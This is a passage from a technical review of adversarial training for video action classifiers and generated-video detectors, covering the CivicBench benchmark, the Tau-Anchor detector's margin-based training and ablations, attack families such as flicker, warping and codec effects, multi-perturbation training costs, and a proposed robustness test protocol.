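Training on PGD also protected against scattered pixels, and training on rectangles also protected against borders, but neither helped much against the other two attacks. Separate statistics doubled the share of videos classified correctly under every attack. On HMDB-51, a harder dataset, that share was only 5.0%.

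An attacker could also target the network that chooses the statistics. When Lo and Patel made the choice by hand, accuracy under PGD was 46.4% with the right set and 21.3% when they attacked and classified the clips with the clean set. An attacker who could steer clips to the wrong set might therefore do considerably more damage. Lo and Patel tried an attack that also aimed to mislead the choosing network, and it did less harm than the ordinary one. But it used only five PGD steps, so this is weak evidence that such an attack can't work. MultiBN also takes a lot of compute to train. Each video needs about 13 passes, ten for the five steps of each of two attacks and three for the update on clean, PGD and rectangle clips.

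Kinfu and Vidal's *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) draws on curriculum adversarial training, in which the attacks start weak and grow stronger as the model improves, and on defences that clean the input with a generative model. Researchers have also continued to look for ways to make adversarial training faster. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), for example, develops a fast version for video.

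### CivicBench as a test of trained detectors

All of these classifiers recognise human actions. For detectors of generated video, CivicBench and its companion detector Tau-Anchor provide the fullest test of adversarial training.

The 10,800 generated clips come from eight open generators, each given the same 1,350 written prompts. The prompts describe nine kinds of scene, such as speeches, press briefings and protests, and use invented names, parties and countries. The 2,632 real clips cover four of the nine kinds and come mainly from the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained the detectors on part of AIGVDBench and on none of these clips, so the results also measure how well the detectors transfer to new footage.

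Real and generated clips from different sources can differ in ways unrelated to forgery. The sampled frame rate alone separates the two classes with an AUC of 0.895, because nearly all the generated clips have 8 frames per second and the real ones have between 6 and 10. When Cakiroglu and colleagues kept only the real clips with exactly 8 frames per second, Tau-Anchor's AUC rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. It stayed between 0.933 and 0.949 when they left out any one source of real footage, so neither frame rate nor any single source seems to explain its accuracy.

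### Margin and reach

Whether a fake stays flagged under attack depends on how far its score lies above the threshold and how far the attacker can lower it. With the score s(x) = w·e(x) + b, the margin of a fake is

ρ(x) = (s(x) − τ) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Dividing by it means that multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't make a detector look ten times safer. The reach is the largest drop the attacker can cause within the budget,

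r(x, ε) = max over x′ within ε of x of (s(x) − s(x′)) / ‖w‖.

The detector flags the fake under every permitted perturbation if and only if ρ(x) ≥ r(x, ε). A real clip stays unflagged when its score is further below τ than the attacker can raise it.

The condition is true almost by definition, since it applies the threshold test to the worst clip the attacker can make. For the adversarially trained detectors, the measured reach at 4 gray levels was 3.8 to 4.4 times the reach at 1, so it grows almost in proportion to the budget. Dividing a clip's margin by its reach at 1 gray level therefore estimates the budget at which its label will flip. If a fake scores 0.6 above the threshold and an attack of 1 gray level lowers its score by 0.2, its label should hold up to about 3 gray levels. Estimates made this way came within 11 percentage points of the actual share of clips that flipped at 4 gray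 levels. The method tends to overestimate the budget needed to flip a label, because PGD may underestimate the reach.

For STREAM, the median fake flips with a change of 0.08 gray levels, far below the smallest change a file can store. For Tau-Anchor, the median is 6.8, but a tenth of its flagged fakes flip at 1.5 or less.

A large margin alone doesn't make a detector robust. On AIGVDBench, an ordinary image network and one pretrained on attacked images gave fakes almost the same median margin, but the reach was 132 times smaller on the pretrained network. Fine-tuning the pretrained network into Tau-Anchor multiplied the margin by about 12 and the reach by about 11, so the typical fake still flipped at around 10 gray levels. The fine-tuning mainly improved accuracy without an attack.

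### How Tau-Anchor trains

Tau-Anchor starts from Δ-CLIP, a large image network already trained on attacked images. It passes each of 11 frames through Δ-CLIP separately, averages the features and computes one score from the average. Training adjusts only the last four of the network's 32 blocks and a few layers after them, including the one that computes the score, so most of the earlier adversarial training stays intact.

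Each training step uses two randomly chosen frames per clip and a one-step attack. The attack starts at a random point within 4 gray levels and moves every pixel by 2 levels, aiming to make the model classify fakes as real and real clips as fake. The model trains on the clean and attacked versions together, with a penalty if its features move far from those of the original network. A step takes about three forward-backward passes, plus a forward pass through the original network. Training takes about half an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

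The new ingredient is a loss at the threshold the detector will use. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, ignores that threshold. Suppose the operator has to set τ at a score of 3 to keep false alarms at 5%. An attacked fake that scores 3.1 is only just flagged, but the standard loss reads 3.1 as about 96% certainty and pushes the clip up with 4% of its maximum strength. Tau-Anchor adds

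γ · log(1 + exp((κ − ρ(x + δ)) / κ)),

where κ is the target margin and γ the weight of the term. The push is strongest for attacked fakes below τ, stays strong up to a margin of κ, and fades beyond it. Since τ moves as the model learns, training re-estimates it every 100 steps as the score that 5% of a sample of real training clips exceed.

### Results in both directions

The attacker knew the full detector. The next table gives the share of all CivicBench fakes that stay flagged and the share of attacked real clips that are flagged. Each threshold is set for 5% false alarms on CivicBench's real clips. CLIP is an image network trained on pictures and captions. The plain CLIP detector and the two "robust" detectors all compute a linear score from a network's features, but the robust ones use networks trained on attacked images, following a method by Mavali and colleagues.

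| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | 1 gray level | 2 | 4 | Real clips flagged, 1 gray level | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM | 30.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Robust CLIP | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Robust Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
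| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

Under attack at 1 gray level, each of the six published detectors without built-in protection still flagged at most 4.5% of the fakes. At 2 gray levels, Tau-Anchor still flagged 66.8%, against 28.9% for robust CLIP, the best earlier detector. Most of that lead comes from Tau-Anchor flagging more fakes before the attack (77.9%). Of the fakes each detector had flagged before the attack, Tau-Anchor still flagged 86% and robust CLIP 73%. If robust CLIP had also started at 77.9% and kept its 73% rate, it would have flagged about 57% of all fakes under attack, closing roughly three quarters of the gap.

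Framing at 2 gray levels raised Tau-Anchor's false alarms from 8% to 14%. The 8% baseline exceeds the intended 5% because the sample contains many legislature clips, which Tau-Anchor flags unusually often. The robust Δ-CLIP detector is harder to frame, but it misses more than four fifths of the fakes. At its threshold from training, it flags 35.1% of unattacked real clips.

Tau-Anchor's results vary widely by generator. At 2 gray levels, it kept 99.6% of the fakes from SANA-Video but only 40.1% of those from LTX-Video. Its AUC fell to 0.715 on a set of 71 official statements and 213 fakes from outside the benchmark, although no published detector without built-in protection exceeded 0.462. When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained it on GenVidBench, whose generators date from 2023, its AUC on CivicBench dropped to 0.791, slightly below STREAM's 0.805 with the same training data.

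### What the parts contribute

The ablations change one part of the recipe at a time. They use the first 120 attacked clips of each class, so Tau-Anchor's figures differ slightly from those above. With weight averaging, the finished detector uses a running average of its weights during training instead of the last set.

| Version | AUC, no attack | Fakes flagged at 2 gray levels | At 4 | Real clips flagged at 4 |
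|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 69.2% | 59.3% | 21.1% |
| Without the margin term | 0.938 | 67.3% | 54.6% | 25.7% |
| Mądry's objective | 0.935 | 69.1% | 55.1% | 23.9% |
| TRADES | 0.916 | 63.4% | 54.0% | 28.4% |
| Training attacks on fakes only | 0.946 | 71.4% | 55.9% | 26.6% |
| Without weight averaging | 0.929 | 67.1% | 61.0% | 28.4% |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.638 | 13.4% | 10.8% | 10.1% |

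Fine-tuning matters far more than anything else. To test whether it has to include attacks, the team trained a version without attacks or the margin term. Its clean AUC was 0.914. Among fakes that both this version and Tau-Anchor flagged, attacks at 4 gray levels hid 33.3% from this version and 15.1% from Tau-Anchor. The difference was only 8.7 percentage points at 2 gray levels, so Δ-CLIP's earlier training provides most of the protection against these weaker attacks.

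Adversarial training that perturbs only fake videos gives the best AUC on clean videos and detects the most fakes when attacks change pixels by up to 2 gray levels. At 4 gray levels, it detects fewer fakes and makes framing (getting real videos flagged as fake) easier. This version would have looked best in a test that covered only evasion at small perturbation budgets.

The standard Mądry objective performs almost as well as Tau-Anchor when it uses the same network, training attack and weight averaging. They tie at 1 and 2 gray levels. At 4, Mądry's objective lost 10.6 percentage points more on the 179 attacked fakes that both had flagged. Tau-Anchor stayed narrowly ahead when each method was trained three times. Its weakest run still flagged 68.4% of the attacked fakes at 4 gray levels, compared with 67.5% for the strongest Mądry run. Framing rates were the same on average.

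Tau-Anchor's lead over Mądry's objective doesn't carry over to other footage. Of 200 attacked fakes from AIGVDBench, six were still flagged at 4 gray levels only with Tau-Anchor, and four only with Mądry's objective. On a collection that includes recent commercial generators, Mądry's objective kept slightly more fakes flagged at 2 gray levels (35.1% against 30.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. A developer who used Mądry's objective with a robust pretrained network would get most of the benefit.

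The margin term has a narrower effect, which fits the theory. It raised the budget needed to flip the weakest tenth of fakes from 1.9 to 3.0 gray levels and left the median unchanged. The team also tried adding the term for real clips, with a rule set in advance for whether to keep it. They dropped this addition because it didn't measurably reduce framing, and the share of attacked fakes that got through at 4 gray levels rose from 20.1% to 29.3%.

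The TRADES row probably understates how well TRADES can perform, because that version also lacks the extra weight that Tau-Anchor and the Mądry version give to fakes from difficult generators. Removing only those weights from Tau-Anchor lowered its AUC to 0.921, almost the TRADES figure. Adding the margin term to TRADES raised the share of fakes it kept at 4 gray levels from 54.0% to 56.4%.

### Stronger attacks, and a detector that ignores order

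Training with one-step attacks can also mask a model's gradients, so that they no longer point towards changes that would fool it. PGD would then miss attacks that work, and Tau-Anchor would look more robust than it is. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size and restarts five times, broke only one of 196 attacked fakes that PGD had not. On a smaller sample of 20 fakes and 20 real clips, the Square attack, which uses only the model's scores, added nothing. On AIGVDBench, running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 100 found no new evasion with a budget of 4 gray levels. With budgets of 16 and 32 gray levels, PGD got 97% and 100% of the AIGVDBench fakes past the detector, which would be very hard with useless gradients. These checks make it unlikely that masked gradients explain the robustness at small budgets, though a better attack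 could still succeed.

A more basic limit is that Tau-Anchor, like any detector that averages over frames, ignores their order, so it can't use unnatural movement as evidence. A fake video with convincing single frames but implausible motion would have a good chance of passing as real, even without an adversarial attack.

Averaging helps against attacks on a few frames because the unchanged frames still count toward the average. Cakiroglu and colleagues used PGD to change the three of 11 frames with the largest gradients by up to 32 gray levels, which left 8/11 of the average to the other frames. This hid 8% of 39 fakes, while changing all 11 frames within the same limit hid every one. The test used AIGVDBench, where Tau-Anchor's fakes are much harder to hide than on CivicBench, so the three-frame attack could succeed more often on political video.

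The team did not test flickering, temporally coherent or frame-resampling attacks. PGD could have found a flickering or coherent pattern within its budget of 4 gray levels, so the results provide some evidence about faint versions of those attacks. They don't cover the much stronger flicker that Pony and colleagues used, or attacks that drop, repeat or retime frames, which a pixel budget can't describe.

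### Adversarial training for a different purpose

*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses adversarial training, but mainly to help the detector recognise fakes from generators it has never seen. Its method, FORGE, perturbs the detector's features, whereas Tau-Anchor's training perturbs pixels.

The detector turns a video into tokens, each a list of numbers that describes a small part of it. FORGE measures how strongly each token affects a guess about which generator made the video and the verdict of real or fake. It then perturbs the 10% of tokens that matter most for the guess and comparatively little for the verdict. The detector trains on both the original and perturbed tokens, with a penalty when its answers for the two differ. This is meant to stop it from relying on quirks of particular generators.

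After training on ten generators, FORGE reached an average F1 of 92.6 on 29 held-out sets, against 87.3 for the best competitor. (F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.) Without the sets from newer or older relatives of the training generators, the scores were 90.5 and 84.7. The choice of which tokens to perturb explains most of the gain, since perturbing random tokens gave 86.0 and perturbing none gave 85.6.

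Zhou and colleagues also ran white-box PGD on the tokens instead of the pixels. FORGE's F1 fell to 50.1, compared with 24.9 for a plain CLIP detector. An uploader can't edit tokens directly, and the test doesn't measure how far a small pixel change can move them, which determined the reach in the CivicBench experiments. FORGE's F1 stayed above 83 when the team removed frames at random, but that is a much easier test than removing frames chosen to fool the detector. Like SpInShield, which trains on altered temporal amplitudes, FORGE prepares a detector for one kind of change, and its results are weak evidence about attacks on pixels.

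## What training against temporally coherent attacks would need to cover

Tau-Anchor trains on faint pixel changes and SpInShield on altered temporal amplitudes. There is no known deepfake detector whose developers trained it specifically on perturbations that change smoothly over time. A developer might think this unnecessary, because a smooth perturbation is only one of the many that a pixel budget allows:

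1. A temporally coherent perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε belongs to the set of all clip perturbations of that size.
2. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that any perturbation in this set can cause.
3. Adversarial training therefore covers coherent attacks too.

A detector that is robust to every perturbation in a set is also robust to the temporally coherent ones in it, because the highest loss over part of a set can't exceed the highest loss over the whole set. If a detector still flagged 60% of fakes under every perturbation of up to 4 gray levels, it would flag at least 60% under every coherent or flickering perturbation of that size. But an attacker can use changes outside the set, and training may miss the worst perturbations inside it. A codec can also move the attacked clip out of the set before the detector receives it.

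### Changes larger than the pixel budget

Flicker can easily exceed the perturbation budget. Pony and colleagues' universal flicker pattern needed 51 gray levels to fool I3D on 93% of videos, far more than the 4 allowed in training.

Warping exceeds the per-pixel limit wherever the picture has sharp edges. If an edge separates a dark pixel at 60 from a bright one at 180, shifting the picture sideways by a quarter of a pixel changes the pixel at the edge by a quarter of the difference, or 30 gray levels. Few viewers would notice the shift. Dropping or repeating a frame can cause even larger changes around a moving mouth.

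Temporal filtering can change pixels slightly or substantially. The fixed filters that Gu and colleagues tested changed pixels by only about 0.4 to 1.2 gray levels on average. But a filter scales the variation already in the video. If one wave in the brightness of a moving lip has an amplitude of 40 gray levels, raising that amplitude to 165%, the most their adaptive attack allowed, can change a pixel by 26.

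It makes more sense to give each family of attacks its own constraint and limit than to enlarge a single pixel budget until it contains them all. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal trained an action classifier with PGD at several budgets. Training at 4 gray levels left it with 70.1% accuracy on clean videos and 40.5% under attacks of 4 gray levels. Training at 12 reduced those figures to 34.3% and 24.8%. An arbitrary perturbation of 12 gray levels can hide much of what the model needs, and one of 51 could repaint much of a face. A flickering perturbation of 51 gray levels has only 48 free values in a 16-frame clip, so it can't redraw parts of the image.

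### Perceptual limits for changes over time

Those limits should depend on what a viewer would accept, which is hard to measure. An attacker could brighten every frame by 5 gray levels, or alternately brighten one frame and darken the next by 5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of distortion based on squared pixel error, is about 34 decibels in both cases. However, the first video looks slightly brighter, while the second flashes 12.5 times a second at 25 frames per second. Any measure that compares each frame only with its own original fails to account for how the distortion changes between frames.

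The two size measures used by Pony and colleagues do distinguish the videos. Thickness (the mean offset) is 5 for both, while roughness (the mean change in offset between frames) is 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Neither measure shows how visible the flicker is, which also depends on its frequency, how much of the picture flickers and the brightness of the screen. The finding that a smoother pattern can be less noticeable than a thinner one is based on a single clip.

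Gu and colleagues also compared the estimated motion in clean and filtered clips. For their four attacks, the cosine similarity was between 0.952 and 0.980, where 1 means the same direction of motion. This is a useful check on filtering and warping, but a change in overall brightness would barely affect the similarity because it doesn't alter the motion.

Pony and colleagues avoid patterns confined to a few frames because a brief, isolated change looks unnatural. The number of altered frames is therefore a poor measure of how visible a sparse attack is, and the limit also has to cover the size of the change within those frames.

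Someone posting a deepfake may not need an invisible perturbation. Viewers are used to bad lighting and cheap cameras, so flicker that they notice but blame on a lamp may work just as well. The best way to set a limit on flicker or warping would be to show people attacked and unattacked clips and ask whether anything seems wrong with them. Until someone does this for deepfakes, any such limit is partly a guess.

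### What a few gradient steps miss

The containment argument also holds only if training finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Suppose that perturbation would raise a clip's loss to 2.0, but ten steps of PGD reach only 1.2. The model then learns to resist the weaker attack. An attack that optimizes only 48 flicker values might reach 1.5, because it has far fewer values to choose and the gradient for each one combines information from a whole frame. The flickering perturbation would then raise the loss more than anything the model trained on, even though it lies inside the set.

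PGD's strength on video depends heavily on its step size. Kinfu and Vidal found that the best step for a perturbation budget ε was about 0.2(ε + 1), which is 1 gray level when ε is 4 and 1.8 when ε is 8. Much smaller steps made the attack very weak, and the loss stopped changing once the step reached twice the budget. A developer who copies the settings from an image model could easily train against a weak attack without knowing it.

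Strangely, training against a better-tuned attack gave worse results. The table shows the same classifier's accuracy on UCF-101 after four kinds of training. All the test attacks used the best step size.

| Training | No attack | 4 gray levels | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% |
| Budget 8, best step | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Budget 8, step of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
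| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |

Kinfu and Vidal conclude that weaker training attacks give a stronger defence. I find it more likely that the optimisation failed, since a model with 28.8% clean accuracy hasn't learned the task. Raising the attack budget gradually gives good results, which fits that explanation because the model can learn the task before it faces strong attacks. Either way, choosing the right objective doesn't ensure that training achieves it.

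The number of frames attacked during training also matters. Tau-Anchor attacks two randomly chosen frames per training clip. This does little harm to Tau-Anchor because it averages frames, but a clip-level detector trained the same way would never encounter a perturbation whose effect depends on all 16 frames.

### When the codec moves a clip outside the set

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a detector for C(x) + δ, where C(x) is the video after the platform re-encodes it and δ is a perturbation added afterward. But an attacker perturbs a fake before uploading it, so the detector receives C(x + δ). In the earlier rounding example, a change of one gray level grew to 2.5 after decoding, so training with a budget of 1 would not cover it.

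More often the codec weakens the perturbation, but a developer can't count on that.

Compression can also remove the evidence of forgery. PTFD, the temporal-frequency detector from *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, performed well under mild compression, but its performance dropped sharply as compression approached the strongest of five levels. Training therefore also needs compressed versions of unattacked clips, because a detector that resists adversarial perturbations may still miss compressed fakes.

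### The requirements

These failures suggest a broader training objective. Let S_k be the set of perturbations that family k allows, with its own constraint and limit. Let s be the frame at which the clip starts, r the frame rate and c the codec settings. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over training videos of

max over k and over δ in S_k of [ the average over s, r and c of L(f_θ(clip from C_c(x + δ) at s and r), y) ].

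The average is taken inside the maximum because the attacker must choose δ before knowing how the platform will sample and compress the video. The perturbation must cover more frames than one clip, and training then cuts clips from it at random. Frame rate also matters because a pattern that alternates between +4 and −4 becomes a constant +4 if the platform keeps every second frame. A detector trained only on the alternating pattern would then face an attack it was not trained on.

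Since the codec has no useful gradient, training can run the real codec to compute the loss and use a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Training also has to include attacks on real clips as well as fakes, because a detector that resists only evasion may become more vulnerable to attacks that get real clips flagged as fake. The loss has to account for the threshold τ, which the developer should estimate from real clips processed the same way as uploads.

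The table lists the families. The last column concerns detectors of deepfakes or generated video, not action classifiers.

| Family and constraint | Measure of size | Evidence that it matters | Detector trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: any change up to ε in every frame | Largest change per pixel | 1 gray level hides every fake that STREAM would flag | Partly: Tau-Anchor, two frames at a time |
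| Coherent: the pattern changes little between frames, in place or along the motion | Largest change, plus the change between neighbouring frames | Steady patterns survived temporal filters that removed most of PGD's effect on a video encoder | None known |
| Flickering: one colour offset per frame | Thickness and roughness | I3D failed on every attacked clip at a mean of 2.6 gray levels | None known |
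| Sparse: changes in at most K frames | K, plus the largest change in those frames | One altered frame in 40 fooled a recurrent action classifier on 59.7% of videos | None known |
| Spectral: amplitudes change and phases stay | Largest relative change in amplitude, plus the largest pixel change | Nine detectors fell to average AUCs of 56 to 71 | SpInShield |
| Warped or retimed: pixels move, or frames drop out or repeat | Distance moved, in pixels or frames | Weak: a warping attack fooled action classifiers on 9.6% of videos in tests by Plinskiy and colleagues | None known |
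| Through the codec: any of the above, followed by re-encoding | Size before encoding, plus the codec settings | 74% of evasions of STREAM survived default compression | None known |

FORGE, the detector by Zhou and colleagues, isn't in the table because its training perturbs features rather than the video itself. Gu and colleagues used SpInShield's codec and frame-rate tests only for evaluation, so those tests don't count as training.

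The best evidence that flicker needs its own training comes from Kinfu and Vidal. They trained an action classifier on four kinds of video attack other than flicker, more often using the kinds that caused the highest loss at that point in training. The next table gives accuracy on 100 videos, averaged over three settings of each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on the first four attacks |
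|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Most important frames, one step | 0% | 74.4% |
| Most important frames, one after another | 0% | 74.9% |
| Random patch | 7.0% | 67.5% |
| Border of the frame | 0% | 80.2% |
| Flickering | 42.3% | 53.1% |

Training on the other attacks helped a little against flicker, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the test used only 100 videos. A version that also cleaned the video with a generative network reached 58.1%. However, the attacks did not take that network into account, and the model scored higher under the four training attacks than on clean video, so its results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

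### Robustness to several kinds of perturbation

Adding attack families to the training set has a drawback besides the extra computation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied still-image classifiers and found that resisting one kind of perturbation can make a model more vulnerable to another.

Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple made-up task. Each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, each of which is barely related to the label. An attacker who changes every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones together but not the strong one, so this attack defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features. An attacker who puts the whole change into one feature can reverse the strong one but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones, so this attack defeats a classifier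 that relies on the strong feature. No classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

A sparse attack on video resembles the concentrated change, and a faint perturbation of every frame resembles the spread-out one. Averaging over frames limits the harm from the sparse attack but not from the faint perturbation. The comparison is only an analogy, and real video may contain features that survive both attacks.

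There are two obvious ways to train on several families. With n families, the average objective is

(1/n) · [ max over δ in S_1 of L + … + max over δ in S_n of L ],

and the worst-case objective keeps only the largest of those n losses. Suppose detector A has a loss of 0.1 under four families and 3.0 under flicker, while detector B has 0.8 under all five. The average is 0.68 for A and 0.8 for B, so the average objective prefers A. An attacker who knows the detector would simply use flicker against A. The worst-case objective prefers B, and it matches the threat better.

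In practice the two gave similar results. Tramèr and Boneh used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and two kinds of attack. One could change every value by up to 4 gray levels. The other could change values by any amount as long as the changes totaled no more than 2,000. The table shows the share of images classified correctly under whichever attack was worse for that image.

| Training | Correct under both attacks |
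|---|---|
| Small changes everywhere | 16.4% |
| Limited total change | 53.1% |
| Both, average objective | 59.4% |
| Both, worst-case objective | 61.1% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% |

Training on both attacks was clearly better than training on one, but it still left a loss of about five points. The models trained on both classified every training image correctly, so much of the difficulty was in generalizing robustness to new images.

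Attackers can also combine types of perturbation. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker chose either a pixel perturbation or a rotation and shift for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. A detector trained separately on flicker and on pixel changes might likewise fail against an attack that combines faint versions of the two.

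Later work has mostly looked for training that needs less computation or is better balanced. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) builds a single perturbation and, according to Lo and Patel, picks at each step the type of change that raises the loss most. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that pick one attack type at random for each update, or that favour the types a model currently resists least. It warns that this adjustment takes a lot of computation when there are many types. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) judges that the gains from all these approaches remain limited, and that larger models and ensembles are too resource-intensive to be practical.

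### What it would cost

With five attack families and ten steps per attack, generating the attacks takes 50 forward-backward passes per clip. Training on the five attacked versions takes another 5, for a total of 55.

| Method | Passes per clip |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| One family, ten steps | 11 |
| One of five families, chosen at random | 11 |
| Five families, training on the worst | about 53 |
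| Five families, training on all | 55 |
| The same, with each attack step averaged over four starts or codec settings | 205 |

Training on only the worst attack saves little computation, because the developer still has to compute all five to find it. Choosing one at random needs much less, but the model then trains on each attack family only a fifth as often.

A video model that normally trains in two days would need 110 days at 55 passes per step. Fine-tuning would take less time. Tau-Anchor trains in about half an hour with roughly three passes per step, so 55 passes would take about nine hours, or about 50 hours if each step used all 11 frames instead of two. These estimates don't include time for the codec, which would have to run thousands of times.

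### Would it be better to ignore frame order?

A developer could avoid part of the problem by building a detector that averages over frames, as Tau-Anchor does, because an attacker can't exploit relations between frames that the detector never computes. Training then needs fewer frames at a time and has fewer attack families to cover.

A detector that uses only single frames is still vulnerable to flicker, constant patterns and ordinary pixel attacks, since each changes individual frames. It also loses temporal evidence, which may become more important as generated frames improve. In tests reported in *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, blur and resizing hurt two detectors that use spatial evidence much more than they hurt two that use temporal evidence. A platform using a single-frame detector could therefore lose accuracy on blurred or shrunken uploads, even without an attacker.

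Results for action classifiers don't show that ignoring frame order is necessary for robustness. In VCR-Bench, attacks succeeded on 58.4% of the videos that TSN, which averages scores from separate frames, had labelled correctly. The mean for 19 classifiers was 65.2%. The rate was slightly lower than TSN's for TSM, which mixes features from neighbouring frames, at 54.9%, and lowest for TAdaFormer, which also models time, at 49.5%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of order.

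A platform could run both kinds of detector and flag a clip if either one does. If evasion succeeds 40% of the time against one and 50% against the other, and the failures are independent, only 20% of fakes evade both. But if framing succeeds 10% of the time against one and 20% against the other, 28% of attacked real clips get flagged. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker can optimise one perturbation against both detectors. As Tramèr and Boneh point out, combining two models that each resist one kind of perturbation may produce a system that resists neither.

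I would still start with the averaging detector because it is the only design with decent published results under pixel attacks in both directions. A temporal detector would be worth adding once it passes the same tests.

### A test protocol

A test of such a detector should measure whether it is robust to attacks it was not trained on. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does this for still images with 23 types of perturbation at test time. No comparable test exists for video deepfakes, but existing tools could help build one. Cakiroglu and colleagues have released a package that runs their attacks on any detector. VCR-Bench standardises clip sampling and preprocessing, although none of its 14 attacks is a flickering attack.

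A reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Fix the system first.** The developer settles the weights, the threshold, the face finder, the clip sampling and the range of codec settings before the attacker begins.
2. **Hold out whole families.** With five families, the developer trains five detectors, each without one family, and tests each on the family it missed. The final detector trains on all five and faces a sixth, such as retiming, as well as mixtures. Holding out a different budget of the same attack is a much easier test.
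3. **Attack the uploaded file.** The attacker perturbs the full video, saves it in whole gray levels and passes every frame through the real codec. The test then draws the clip's start at random. The attacker knows the system and the range of settings, but not the random draw.
4. **Use more than one kind of search.** Gradient attacks need several restarts and tuned step sizes, and some attacks should use only scores. In one experiment by Tramèr and Boneh, training on three kinds of perturbation appeared to protect a model of handwritten digits, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%.
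5. **Keep the strongest result for each clip.** If flicker hides 20 of 100 flagged fakes, a coherent pattern hides 25, and 10 fakes are in both groups, then 35 fakes are vulnerable. Reporting the two attacks separately would hide this.
6. **Report both directions at the deployed threshold.** The results should give the share of all fakes that stay flagged and the share of real clips that the detector flags under attack, next to both figures for clips that went through the codec unattacked. AUC can be an addition but not a substitute.
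7. **Ask people to watch the clips.** Viewers should judge attacked and unattacked versions without knowing which is which, at normal speed and on ordinary screens.

The number of clips also matters. If about half of 100 attacked fakes are still flagged, the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods. With 400 fakes, it is about 5 points.
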